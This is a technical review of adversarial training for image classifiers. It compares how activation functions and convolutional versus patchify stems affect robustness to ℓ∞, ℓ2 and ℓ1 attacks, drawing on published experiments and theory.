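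The attack uses only the sign of the pixel's gradient, so a missing contribution can reverse the direction the pixel moves. Suppose the unit starts at −0.05 and the rest of the network contributes −3 to the same pixel's gradient. With ReLU, the unit contributes 0, so the gradient is 0 − 3 = −3 and the attack darkens the pixel by 4/255. With Softplus, the unit contributes 3.8, so the gradient is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8 and the attack brightens the pixel by 4/255.

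In a network that uses ReLU in its forward pass, darkening the pixel leaves the unit switched off and raises the loss by 3 × 0.0157 = 0.047. Brightening it raises the unit's input by 0.157, from −0.05 to 0.107. The unit then adds 0.107 to the loss, while the brighter pixel itself lowers the loss by 0.047, for a net rise of 0.060. Following the Softplus slope means brightening the pixel, which produces the stronger adversarial example even though that slope is wrong at the starting point.

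The Softplus slope doesn't always give the better direction. If the rest of the network contributed −3.5, darkening the pixel would be slightly better (0.055 against 0.052), but the Softplus gradient would still point toward brightening it. In this example, the Softplus slope gives the better direction when the other contributions lie between 0 and about −3.4, and the worse one when they lie between −3.4 and −3.8. Outside these ranges, both slopes give the same direction.

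The softened slope often works better than ReLU's true slope because it is ReLU's slope averaged over a neighbourhood of the input. If we add random noise from a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 0.18 to a ReLU's input x, the chance that the result is positive is exactly σ(10x), the slope of Parametric Softplus. An attack that moves every pixel by several steps at once can push a unit well away from where it started, and for a move that large, the average is often a better guide than the slope at one point.

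In the outer step, the weights that feed the unit get no update from this image if the attack leaves the unit's input at −0.05, and the full update if it leaves the input at +0.05. The attack's random start can determine which happens.

### Smoothing only the backward pass

To isolate the effect of the slopes, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks that always used ReLU in the forward pass. In the backward pass of the inner step, the outer step, or both, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of Parametric Softplus (α = 10). They otherwise trained and tested the networks as in their comparison of activation functions.

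| Softened slopes in | Clean accuracy | PGD-200 accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% | |
| inner step (attack) | 68.3% | 34.5% | 1.5 |
| outer step (weight update) | 69.4% | 35.8% | 2.8 |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% | 3.9 |

These are single runs, but even the smallest gain is well above the run-to-run spread that Peng and colleagues measured. The two separate gains sum to 4.3 (1.5 + 2.8), close to the gain from both changes together, and the outer step contributes more. Xie and colleagues found that softening the outer step lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network fitted its adversarial examples better.

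When only the inner step changes, clean accuracy falls, as we would expect if the training examples were harder. Xie and colleagues checked whether they were harder by attacking two finished ResNet-50 networks with PGD-1. Using softened slopes in the attack lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on a network with standard training, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. For most of adversarial training, the network under attack is more like the second, so softened slopes probably make the attack only slightly stronger.

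If ReLU's slopes merely made training less efficient, more computation ought to fix the problem. Xie and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- A second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. It's a partial remedy for the inner step, but it gained less than half as much as softened slopes did, and softened slopes need no additional passes.
- Doubling the training to 200 epochs, which cost the ReLU network 1.8 points of robust accuracy, lowered its training loss to 2.62, close to the 2.59 from softening the outer step. The network still finished 4.6 points below the one with softened updates.

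So two networks can fit one-step adversarial examples about equally well and differ a lot under a strong attack.

The same substitution in standard training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.0%, a gain that could be noise. In adversarial training, the identical change to the weight updates raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.8. Training loss fell by 3.3% in standard training (from 1.22 to 1.18) and by 4.4% in adversarial training. Better weight updates therefore help the network fit its training data by a similar proportion in both cases, and the large difference appears only on test images under attack.

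### The other 5.4 points

Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points, and softened backward passes explain at most 3.9 of them. In another of Xie and colleagues' networks, using Parametric Softplus in the forward pass too raised robust accuracy from 36.9% to 38.7%, a gain of 1.8 points. Switching from there to SiLU raised it to 42.3%, a further gain of 3.6 points.

The 1.8-point difference may come from the backward pass matching the forward pass. With ReLU in the forward pass and Softplus in the backward pass, the backward pass computes a vector that isn't the gradient of the network's loss. Using Softplus in both passes makes it the true gradient again, but it also changes what every unit outputs, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

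The original argument distinguishes only between smooth and non-smooth functions, so it cannot explain the last 3.6 points, because Parametric Softplus and SiLU are both smooth. SiLU bends more gradually. Between inputs of −0.2 and +0.2, its slope rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the slope of Parametric Softplus rises from 0.12 to 0.88. An explanation has to involve the degree of smoothness or some other property of the curve.

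### Smoothness and the search for perturbations

Xie and colleagues connect their results to earlier theory by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Their attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited average distance, instead of moving each picture within a fixed limit. To make the problem tractable, they replace the limit with a price. The attacker can turn a picture z₀ into any z, but pays for the distance:

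$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \max_z\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, γ is the penalty weight, and c is a distance penalty such as half the squared distance. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then has upward curvature of at most L, and the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ is larger than L, the penalized loss curves downward everywhere, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly.

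The single peak also helps the outer step. Sinha and colleagues prove that when the weights change slightly, the worst-case image changes at most in proportion, by a factor that grows as γ approaches L. The gradient of the robust loss therefore changes gradually, and stochastic gradient descent converges at the same rate as in ordinary smooth training. ReLU networks have no finite L because their slopes jump. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst-case input for these networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They recommend ELU or sigmoid activations instead.

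The guarantee covers only small perturbations, because a large penalty γ keeps the attacker close to the original image. In one dimension, the attacker's best perturbation is the loss's slope divided by γ, so when γ is above L, it cannot exceed the largest slope divided by L. For a single unit with a weight of 10, this limit is 0.04 with Parametric Softplus at α = 10 and 0.22 with SiLU. A function that bends more gently extends the guarantee to larger perturbations, about five times larger here, which fits the gap between the two functions on ImageNet.

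Real networks have many layers, which shrinks the range of perturbation sizes over which the bound is useful. *MixTrain* (2018), a paper on verifiable robustness, gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.1 as an example within that range, but the usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size about 60 times larger. The theory also assumes that the attacker gets close to the maximum loss, whereas Xie and colleagues trained with a one-step attack. Their inner-step experiment comes closest to testing the theory. It found a gain, as the theory predicts, but the gain was 1.5 points, the smaller part of the effect.

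### A smooth network still has a non-smooth adversarial loss

When the attack has a fixed size limit instead of a penalty on its size, smooth activations don't make the training problem smooth. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker can move x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε if θ is slightly positive and 1 − ε if θ is slightly negative. Near θ = 0, the gradient with respect to θ is about half the input. For ε = 0.6, it is about 0.8 on the positive side of zero and 0.2 on the negative side, and for ε = 1.2 it is about 1.1 and −0.1. The loss is smooth in θ for any fixed input, but the gradient of the worst-case loss jumps by ε at θ = 0 because the worst input changes abruptly there.

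For general networks, they assume that the weight gradient changes by at most L_θθ per unit change in the weights and by at most L_θx per unit change in the picture. They then prove that the adversarial loss 𝓛_ε satisfies

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The proof compares the worst pictures for the two sets of weights. The first term comes from changing the weights while keeping the picture fixed. The second comes from swapping one worst picture for the other, since two pictures within ε of the same original can be 2ε apart. As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first term shrinks to zero but the second does not, so an arbitrarily small weight update can change the gradient abruptly.

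Liu and colleagues extend the bound to ReLU networks with two more constants. D_θθ is the largest jump in the weight gradient that a tiny change in the weights can cause, and D_θx is the largest jump from a tiny change in the picture. In standard training, both gradients use the same picture, so D_θx drops out. What remains of the bound when the two sets of weights are almost identical is:

| | Smooth activation | ReLU |
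|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | D_θθ |
| Adversarial training | 2εL_θx | 2εL_θx + D_θθ + D_θx |

A kink adds one term to the bound in standard training and two in adversarial training, which is the clearest formal reason to expect it to do more harm in adversarial training. But the table gives only upper limits on the jumps, and nobody has measured these constants for an ImageNet network. A smooth activation removes both D terms but leaves the 2εL_θx term, although it may also change L_θx.

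Two later papers show that a smooth network doesn't guarantee a smooth adversarial loss. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the smoothness of the loss depends on the limit placed on the attack, and that its gradient may not be Lipschitz at some points, meaning no fixed rate bounds how fast it changes. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images.

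Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the problem occurs in practice, at least on small images. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weight gradients almost vanished by the end of standard training but stayed large in adversarial training. A larger ε led to larger gradients and a loss that curved more sharply around the final weights. They then shifted the weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the two sets of adversarial examples. The perturbations were nearly the same when the shift was along a random direction, but very different when it was along the direction of sharpest curvature, as the theory implies.

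These experiments varied ε and kept the activation function fixed. Raising ε gradually at the start of training reduced ResNet-18's robust error by 0.9 to 1.6 points across five attacks, so the training schedule can also recover some of the robustness lost to a difficult loss surface.

None of this theory directly explains the backward-pass experiment. Those networks kept ReLU in the forward pass, so the loss surface had the same kinks as the baseline's. The 3.9 points must have come from moving the pixels and weights in different directions, not from a smoother loss. Xie and colleagues do show a smoother loss surface for a SiLU network around a randomly chosen ImageNet picture, but they plot the loss against changes to the picture, while Liu and colleagues' bound concerns changes to the weights.

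### Smoothness and generalisation

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, use the same leftover term to study robust overfitting. They ask how much the trained network would change if one training picture were different, since a network that barely depends on any single picture should do about as well on new ones. For a convex loss and small enough update steps, they bound the gap between test loss and training loss by

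$$L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_t \alpha_t$$

Here n is the number of training images, α_t is the step size at step t, and L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the weights. L_z is the same constant as Liu and colleagues' L_θx. The 2L/n term is tiny for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. The other term doesn't depend on n and keeps growing as training continues. A similar bound holds without assuming the loss is convex.

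The bound fits what happened to the ReLU network when Xie and colleagues doubled its training. Xiao and colleagues also saw robust overfitting on ImageNet when they trained an already robust ResNet-50 for another 50 epochs. They suggest that a smooth activation such as SiLU might lower L_z, but did not test this.

Xie and colleagues report training losses for their backward-pass experiments but not for SiLU, so their results don't show whether SiLU's gain on ImageNet comes from better fitting or less overfitting. The closest test is a CIFAR-10 comparison by Singla and colleagues, in which SiLU narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets without making the network more robust.

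### Rival explanations

Curvature is the most natural alternative explanation, but it does not predict how activation functions with gentle bends rank in robustness. It could explain why SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, beats Parametric Softplus with α = 10, which has a curvature of 2.5. But plain Softplus has a curvature of only 0.25 and was less robust than SiLU. CELU's curvature is 1/α, so raising α from 1 to 2 halves it, and that lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points. Very sharp bends may still do harm. SmoothReLU reached 40.3% despite starting training with a curvature of 400, but its α is learnable, so its curvature may have fallen a long way.

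Smooth functions may also help by keeping inactive units trainable, but this can't explain most of their gain. Liu and colleagues point out that adversarial training favours dead ReLU units, which output zero for every image, because perturbations can't change a constant output. A dead unit gets no gradient and so can't recover, whereas a function with a small slope for negative inputs would give it some gradient. But SmoothReLU, like ReLU, has zero slope for negative inputs, and it still beat ReLU by 7.3 points.

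Smooth functions may help because they make it easier for the network to fit adversarial examples, which are much harder to fit than clean images (a training loss of 2.71 versus 1.22 for ResNet-50). The CIFAR-10 runs in which SiLU and ELU underfitted and did worse than ReLU support this. If so, smoothness is useful when it makes fitting easier, but a smooth function can also make fitting harder. The 200-epoch ReLU network is a counterexample to this explanation.

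Part of SiLU's gain on ImageNet may be specific to weak training attacks. Gowal and colleagues found only a small lead for SiLU after ten-step training on CIFAR-10, and they note that the ImageNet result was obtained with few attack steps. They also warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks whose gradients mislead an attacker, unless the trainer takes special care. If SiLU mainly protects against the side effects of a one-step attack, its advantage should shrink as the number of steps grows. ReLU gained 0.6 points from a second step, which closed little of the gap with SiLU and is weak evidence against this explanation. Xie and colleagues did not train a SiLU network with two steps, so their results don't show whether it would gain as much.

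## Does a convolutional stem beat a patchify stem?

A convolutional stem clearly beats a patchify stem for ViT-S. Singh and colleagues replaced the network's single patch-cutting layer with a stack of small convolutions, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 rose by about 4 points. The same kind of change raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by about 1 point, which is hard to tell from noise. Both networks gained roughly 10 to 13 points under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, although their training used only ℓ∞ perturbations.

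Convolutional stems vary in design, though, and some do worse than a patchify stem. ResNet-50 already has a convolutional stem, and in two sets of experiments a patchify stem matched or beat it.

### Six stems, layer by layer

The table lists six stems for a 224×224 image. The last column gives the window of input pixels that affects one position in the stem's output.

| Network and stem | Layers | Grid width after each layer | Window |
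|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patchify | 16×16 convolution, stride 16 | 14 | 16×16 |
| ViT-S, convolutional | four 3×3 convolutions, stride 2 | 112, 56, 28, 14 | 31×31 |
| ConvNeXt-T, patchify | 4×4 convolution, stride 4 | 56 | 4×4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | two 3×3 convolutions, stride 2 | 112, 56 | 7×7 |
| ResNet-50, original | 7×7 convolution, stride 2; 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 112, 56 | 11×11 |
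| ResNet-50, postponed downsampling | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 | 7×7 |

In the convolutional stem for ConvNeXt-T, each output of the second layer depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs. Each first-layer output covers 3×3 pixels, and neighbouring ones start 2 pixels apart, so the block covers a window 7 pixels wide. Neighbouring outputs of the whole stem are 4 pixels apart, so their windows overlap by 3 pixels.

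The four-layer stem for ViT-S comes from earlier work on standard training, where it made training more stable and less sensitive to the optimiser and its settings. Its layers have 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels, and each is followed by a layer normalisation and a GELU. ConvNeXt-T needs a 56×56 grid, so its stem can halve the resolution only twice, and Singh and colleagues designed a two-layer version for it. Both versions differ from a patchify stem in several ways at once, with overlapping windows, a grid that shrinks in stages and extra activation layers.

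Postponed downsampling comes from RegNet, a family of convolutional networks derived from ResNet. It removes the max pooling and halves the grid in the first block of the body instead. The total reduction stays the same, but the first block receives a 112×112 grid.

The convolutional stem adds 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T's parameters and 2.9% to its FLOPs. For ViT-S the increases are 3.3% and 8.1%. FLOPs increase more than parameters because a convolution applies its weights at every position and the early grids are large. The second layer of the ViT stem has only 48 × 96 × 9 = 41,472 weights, but it applies them at 3,136 positions, which takes about 130 million FLOPs. The patchify stem has seven times as many weights but applies them at only 196 positions, which takes 58 million FLOPs. The relative increase in FLOPs is smaller for larger networks, at 2.0% for ViT-B.

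### The same networks with both stems

Singh and colleagues trained three small networks with each stem for 300 epochs. They started from weights trained on clean images and used two attack steps and heavy augmentation. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | patchify | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
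| ViT-S | convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patchify | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | patchify | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The convolutional stem also had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the patchify stem under all three recipes that need less compute. Over the four recipes, its lead was 2.6 to 5.2 points for ViT-S, 1.7 to 3.6 for the isotropic ConvNeXt and 0.5 to 1.0 for ConvNeXt-T. The simplest recipe started every weight at random and still gave ViT-S a gain of 2.6 points, its smallest, so pre-training can't fully explain the lead.

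ConvNeXt-T's gain is about as large as the standard error from testing on 5,000 images. The gain is positive in all four comparisons, which is some reassurance, but they use the same test images and so are not independent. Variation between training runs probably matters less. *MIMIR* (2023), which proposes a pre-training method for robust transformers, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 points in PGD accuracy over three runs of ViT-S on ImageNet. This figure covers only one network and one-step training, but it suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from the test sample.

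Most of the 4-point gain in ViT-S seems to come from the convolutional stem's design rather than its extra computation. Singh and colleagues' ViT-M uses 74% more FLOPs than ViT-S and scored 8 points higher after 50 epochs. If robust accuracy grows with the logarithm of FLOPs, the 8.1% increase from the stem is worth about 1 point. This estimate is crude, partly because the ViT-M started from clean weights made with a different recipe.

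Part of the remaining gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy, which the new stem raised by 3.3 points, to 72.5%, in ViT-S. The patchify network kept 64% of its clean accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. At that rate, the network with the new stem would have about 46% robust accuracy, but it reached 48.1%. Roughly half of the gain therefore comes from higher clean accuracy, and half from keeping more of that accuracy under attack.

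### Attacks that were not part of training

In the 300-epoch results, the stem predicts ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy better than the body does. The three patchify networks are within 1.4 points of each other under ℓ2 and within 0.2 under ℓ1, even though one uses attention and another has a completely different layout. The three networks with convolutional stems score about 10 to 13 points higher. Their ℓ∞ accuracies vary more. Among these three, ConvNeXt-T has the highest ℓ∞ accuracy and ViT-S has the highest ℓ2 accuracy.

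But the size of this effect depends on the recipe, and ConvNeXt-T is the clearest case. These are its ℓ2 accuracies as Singh and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Recipe | Patchify | Convolutional | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 28.9% | 40.2% | 11.3 |
| + initial weights from clean training | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.0 |
| + heavy augmentation | 38.1% | 47.8% | 9.7 |
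| + 300 epochs in place of 50 | 38.0% | 48.4% | 10.4 |

Clean pre-training alone brought the patchify network level with the convolutional-stem network. Heavy augmentation then lowered the patchify network's ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points and raised the convolutional-stem network's by 5.4. ℓ1 accuracy showed the same pattern, with a gap of only 0.8 points between the networks in the second row.

A patchify ConvNeXt-T that another group trained for 110 epochs, with one attack step and weak augmentation, also did well on unseen attacks. Singh and colleagues measured its accuracy at 45.3% under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks. The best version with a convolutional stem is only about 3 points better on each, although it is 5 points better under ℓ∞. So a patchify ConvNeXt-T can be fairly robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but it apparently can't keep that robustness while heavy augmentation raises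 its ℓ∞ accuracy, at least under the recipes tried.

Singh and colleagues also ran the swap in reverse on InternImage, a recent convolutional network that learns where each of its filters should sample the image and has a convolutional stem by default. They gave it ConvNeXt's patchify stem, trained it on clean pictures for 50 epochs and then adversarially for another 50. Accuracy stayed at 47.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, but fell from 48.5% to 47.2% under ℓ2 and from 25.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1. They read this as further support for the convolutional stem. The direction of the drops agrees with that, but they are less than a fifth of the ConvNeXt-T gaps, and the patchify version started with 0.7 points less clean accuracy, so the stem barely matters for this network.

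### A patchify stem can beat ResNet's convolutional one

The ResNet-50 results at first seem contradictory. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) changed a ResNet-50 step by step towards a ConvNeXt. They trained each version on clean images, then adversarially for 16 epochs with one attack step, and tested it on 1,000 images with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

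| ResNet-50 | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| patchify stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| GELU in place of ReLU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| patchify stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |

With ReLU, the patchify stem left ℓ∞ accuracy about the same (the standard error is 1.4 points) and more than doubled ℓ2 accuracy. With GELU, it also raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.8 points, so a stem's value depends partly on the activation function used with it.

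The 16-epoch networks were trained with an attack that had no random start, the setting in which catastrophic overfitting is most likely. In longer runs of 100 epochs, Croce and Hein saw it in both ConvNeXt-T and a ResNet-50 with a patchify stem, GELU and convolutions that treat each channel separately. To stop it, they had to use two attack steps for the ConvNeXt-T and three for the ResNet-50. The 16-epoch networks all kept substantial accuracy under a strong attack, so none of them collapsed this way, though the short schedule keeps all their scores low.

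Peng and colleagues also found that the original ResNet-50 stem was weak. With their fast recipe, a 4×4 patchify stem beat it by 1.1 points under PGD-10 at 4/255.

The two lines of evidence are consistent if we distinguish between types of convolutional stem. A stack of 3×3 convolutions is the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, followed by patchify, then ResNet's large kernel with max pooling. This ranking is tentative because it combines results from different network bodies and training recipes. No single experiment compares all three stems in the same network with ℓ2 attacks, and Peng and colleagues tested only ℓ∞.

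### Stride, overlap and channels in ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues tried to find out which property of a convolutional stem helps. They kept the ResNet-50 body and ReLU and changed only the stem.

| Stem | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| original (64 channels) | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 4 (patchify) | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| 2×2 kernel, stride 2 (patchify) | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 3 | 55.8% | 32.4% |
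| 4×4 kernel, stride 2 | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 1 | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| postponed downsampling | 57.1% | 33.1% |
| original with 32 channels | 55.9% | 29.7% |
| original with 96 channels | 57.3% | 32.1% |

With the kernel fixed at 4×4, each reduction in stride raised robust accuracy, by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 points. The individual gains are not much larger than the run-to-run spread in these experiments, but the total gain of 1.5 points is. The strides rank in the same order at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

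A smaller stride makes the grid finer and also makes neighbouring windows overlap. The 2×2 stem with stride 2, which has the finer grid but no overlap, gained only 0.2 points over the 4×4 patchify stem. A 4×4 kernel at the same stride of 2, whose windows do overlap, did 0.9 points better than the 2×2 kernel. Overlap therefore seems to account for most of the gain, although a 4×4 kernel also has four times as many weights as a 2×2 one.

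The sweep keeps the parameter count almost constant, but the computation varies. A stride-1 stem produces 16 times as many positions as a stride-4 stem, so any layer that processes them before the next reduction needs 16 times the computation. Postponed downsampling is more efficient because it reaches the same accuracy with a grid a quarter the size of the stride-1 grid.

Widening the original stem from 64 to 96 channels raised PGD-10 accuracy by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.2, with only 0.01 million more parameters. Narrowing it to 32 channels lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Peng and colleagues attribute that loss to the smaller number of parameters, but this can't be right if a similarly small increase is negligible, as they say. The width of the first layer probably matters in itself, since everything the body learns about the image has to pass through those channels. At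 the larger perturbation limit of 8/255, however, the narrow stem was 0.6 points better than the original, so a wider stem is not always better.

The changes raise accuracy by less in combination than the sum of their separate gains. After adjusting the depth and width of ResNet-50's stages, Peng and colleagues added postponed downsampling and 96 channels together, which raised PGD-10 accuracy by 1.0 point, from 33.9% to 34.9%. On the unmodified network, the two changes had raised it by 2.5 and 1.5 points separately.

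All of these figures come from a ResNet body with one-step adversarial training. This recipe suits ResNets, but a ConvNeXt-T trained with it reached only 10.5% accuracy under PGD-10, so the sweep gives no direct evidence about stems in modern networks.

### Kernel size in ConvNeXt-T, and a problem with initial weights

Singh and colleagues ran a similar search in ConvNeXt-T, with 50 epochs of adversarial training and heavy augmentation. To save computation, they put each new stem, with random weights, in front of a pre-trained body and began adversarial training immediately. The patchify network in the first row had pre-trained weights in both its stem and body.

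| Stem layers (kernel, stride) | Window | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 4×4 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 7×7 | 69.8% | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7, stride 4; 3×3, stride 1 | 15×15 | 67.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| 7×7, stride 2; 3×3, stride 2 | 11×11 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5, stride 2; 3×3, stride 2 | 9×9 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
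| 3×3, stride 2; 3×3, stride 2 | 7×7 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Overlap alone did almost nothing here. The single 7×7 layer with stride 4 has the same window and overlap as the two 3×3 layers in the last row, but it scored 9.4 points lower under ℓ2. Adding a 3×3 layer after the grid had already shrunk to 56×56 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.0 points, so an extra layer alone didn't help either. Every stem that beat patchify by more than a point under ℓ2 shrinks the image in two stages and starts with a kernel of 5×5 or smaller.

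Singh and colleagues suggest that the small ℓ∞ gains in this table come from extra FLOPs. The third row doesn't fit that explanation, because it has the worst score with nearly as many FLOPs as the best ℓ∞ design (4.63 against 4.66 billion).

The ranking of kernel sizes is less certain than it appears in the table, because the stems started from random weights. The 5×5 and 3×3 versions differ there by 3.6 points under ℓ2 and 6.5 under ℓ1, but when Singh and colleagues later gave both proper clean training before the adversarial phase, the differences became negligible on every measure. For the designs with a 7×7 kernel, they report that ℓ∞ accuracy also became very similar after clean training, but they give no ℓ2 or ℓ1 figures. A large first kernel may therefore reduce ℓ2 robustness, or it may only learn more slowly from random weights. They chose the 3×3 design because it needs less computation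 than the 5×5.

Pre-training the chosen stem on clean images also changed the network's accuracy. Under ℓ∞, the network scored 46.2% with a randomly initialized stem, which is lower than the patchify network, and 47.5% with a pre-trained one. Its ℓ2 accuracy stayed at 47.8%, and its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 27.7% to 24.6%. The 1.3-point gain under ℓ∞ is larger than the convolutional stem's whole advantage in ConvNeXt-T under ℓ∞, but small compared with its advantage under ℓ2.

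### How early should a ViT stem shrink the picture?

A ViT stem must shrink each side of the image 16-fold, which allows more ways to arrange the layers. Singh and colleagues tried five arrangements in ViT-S, again attaching randomly initialized stems to pre-trained bodies. The new stems added at most 8.1% to the model's FLOPs.

| Stem | FLOPs (billion) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
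| patchify | 4.61 | 65.1% | 39.2% | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| four 3×3 layers, stride 2; 48, 96, 192, 384 channels | 4.99 | 68.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 27.0% |
| the same with 48, 48, 48, 384 channels | 4.71 | 64.8% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 28.3% |
| two 7×7 layers, stride 4 | 4.78 | 64.5% | 40.3% | 46.2% | 32.3% |
| one 7×7 layer, stride 4; two 3×3 layers, stride 2; one layer without downsampling | 4.84 | 64.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% | 32.6% |
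| two 7×7 layers, stride 4; two layers without downsampling | 4.81 | 64.6% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |

All five convolutional stems beat the patchify stem under ℓ2 by 8 or 9 points, regardless of kernel size, which is another reason to doubt that large first kernels are harmful in themselves. The ℓ∞ gain depends much more on the stem's design. It is 4.1 points for the gradual stem with growing channel counts and almost zero for the stem that does all its shrinking in the first two layers. Cutting the channels in the middle layers reduced the gain by 2.2 points, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that wider stems are more robust. Differences in computation explain little of this, since the convolutional stem that needs the least computation is second best under ℓ∞.

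ℓ1 accuracy moves the other way, and the stems that shrink the picture earliest have the highest. No design in the table is best against every attack, and Singh and colleagues picked theirs for its ℓ∞ accuracy, the quantity that training targets.

### Better pre-training takes up part of the gain

The patchify networks in the experiments above start from ordinary classifiers or from random weights. *MIMIR* instead first trains the transformer to reconstruct clean pictures from adversarially perturbed ones with 75% of their patches hidden, with a penalty that discourages it from storing information about the perturbation. It then applies ordinary adversarial training.

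After 300 epochs of that second phase, ViT-S with a patchify stem scored between 45.9% and 46.2% under AutoAttack, depending on the training attack. With a convolutional stem it scored 48.4%, or 48.1% when the stem was also included in the pre-training. The gain is about 2 points, half of what Singh and colleagues measured. It is smaller almost entirely because the patchify network is about 2 points better than theirs, while the network with the convolutional stem is at most 0.4 points better. The two sets of runs come from separate comparisons, so the exact figure is uncertain.

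A patchify ViT-S may be hard to train adversarially, with a better stem and better initial weights each relieving some of the same difficulty. If so, part of the 4-point gain depends on the training recipe, and the gain should shrink further as recipes improve. *MIMIR* contains no ℓ2 or ℓ1 results for the networks with convolutional stems, so it does not show whether the larger gain against unseen attacks would shrink too.

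## Why do the first layers matter more when training is adversarial?

Changing the stem usually moves clean accuracy by one to four points after standard training, but it can move accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by more than 20 points after adversarial training. No single mechanism explains the difference. Easier optimisation probably accounts for part of the gain under ℓ∞ attacks. Each proposed explanation for the larger gain under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks conflicts with some of the evidence.

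### The same stems in standard and adversarial training

Singh and colleagues' networks with convolutional stems were 0.5 to 1.1 points behind their patchify networks after standard training and ahead after adversarial training. The deficit after standard training seems to occur in whichever stem was added later. The patchify networks had public weights from well-tuned runs, while the new convolutional stems started from random weights and had little time to catch up. In InternImage, where the patchify stem was the new one, the patchify version was behind.

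Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, avoided this problem by training both kinds of vision transformer from random weights. Their convolutional stem is the one that Singh and colleagues later adapted for ViT-S, with an extra 1×1 convolution at the end. They removed one transformer block to pay for it, so the FLOPs stayed almost the same. These are the clean accuracies of their 4-billion-FLOP network, which is close to ViT-S:

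| Epochs of standard training | Patchify | Convolutional | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.3% | 76.0% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 76.7% | 79.1% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 79.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| 400 | 80.4% | 81.4% | 1.0 |

The convolutional stem therefore helps in standard training too, mostly by getting the network to good accuracy sooner. In Singh and colleagues' simplest adversarial recipe, which also ran for 50 epochs from random weights, the stem raised ViT-S's clean accuracy by 1.3 points and its ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.6 points. Both gains are smaller than the 3.7 points in standard training. The recipes differ a lot (Xiao and colleagues used heavy augmentation and tuned the learning rate), but these results don't support the idea that the stem matters more in adversarial training.

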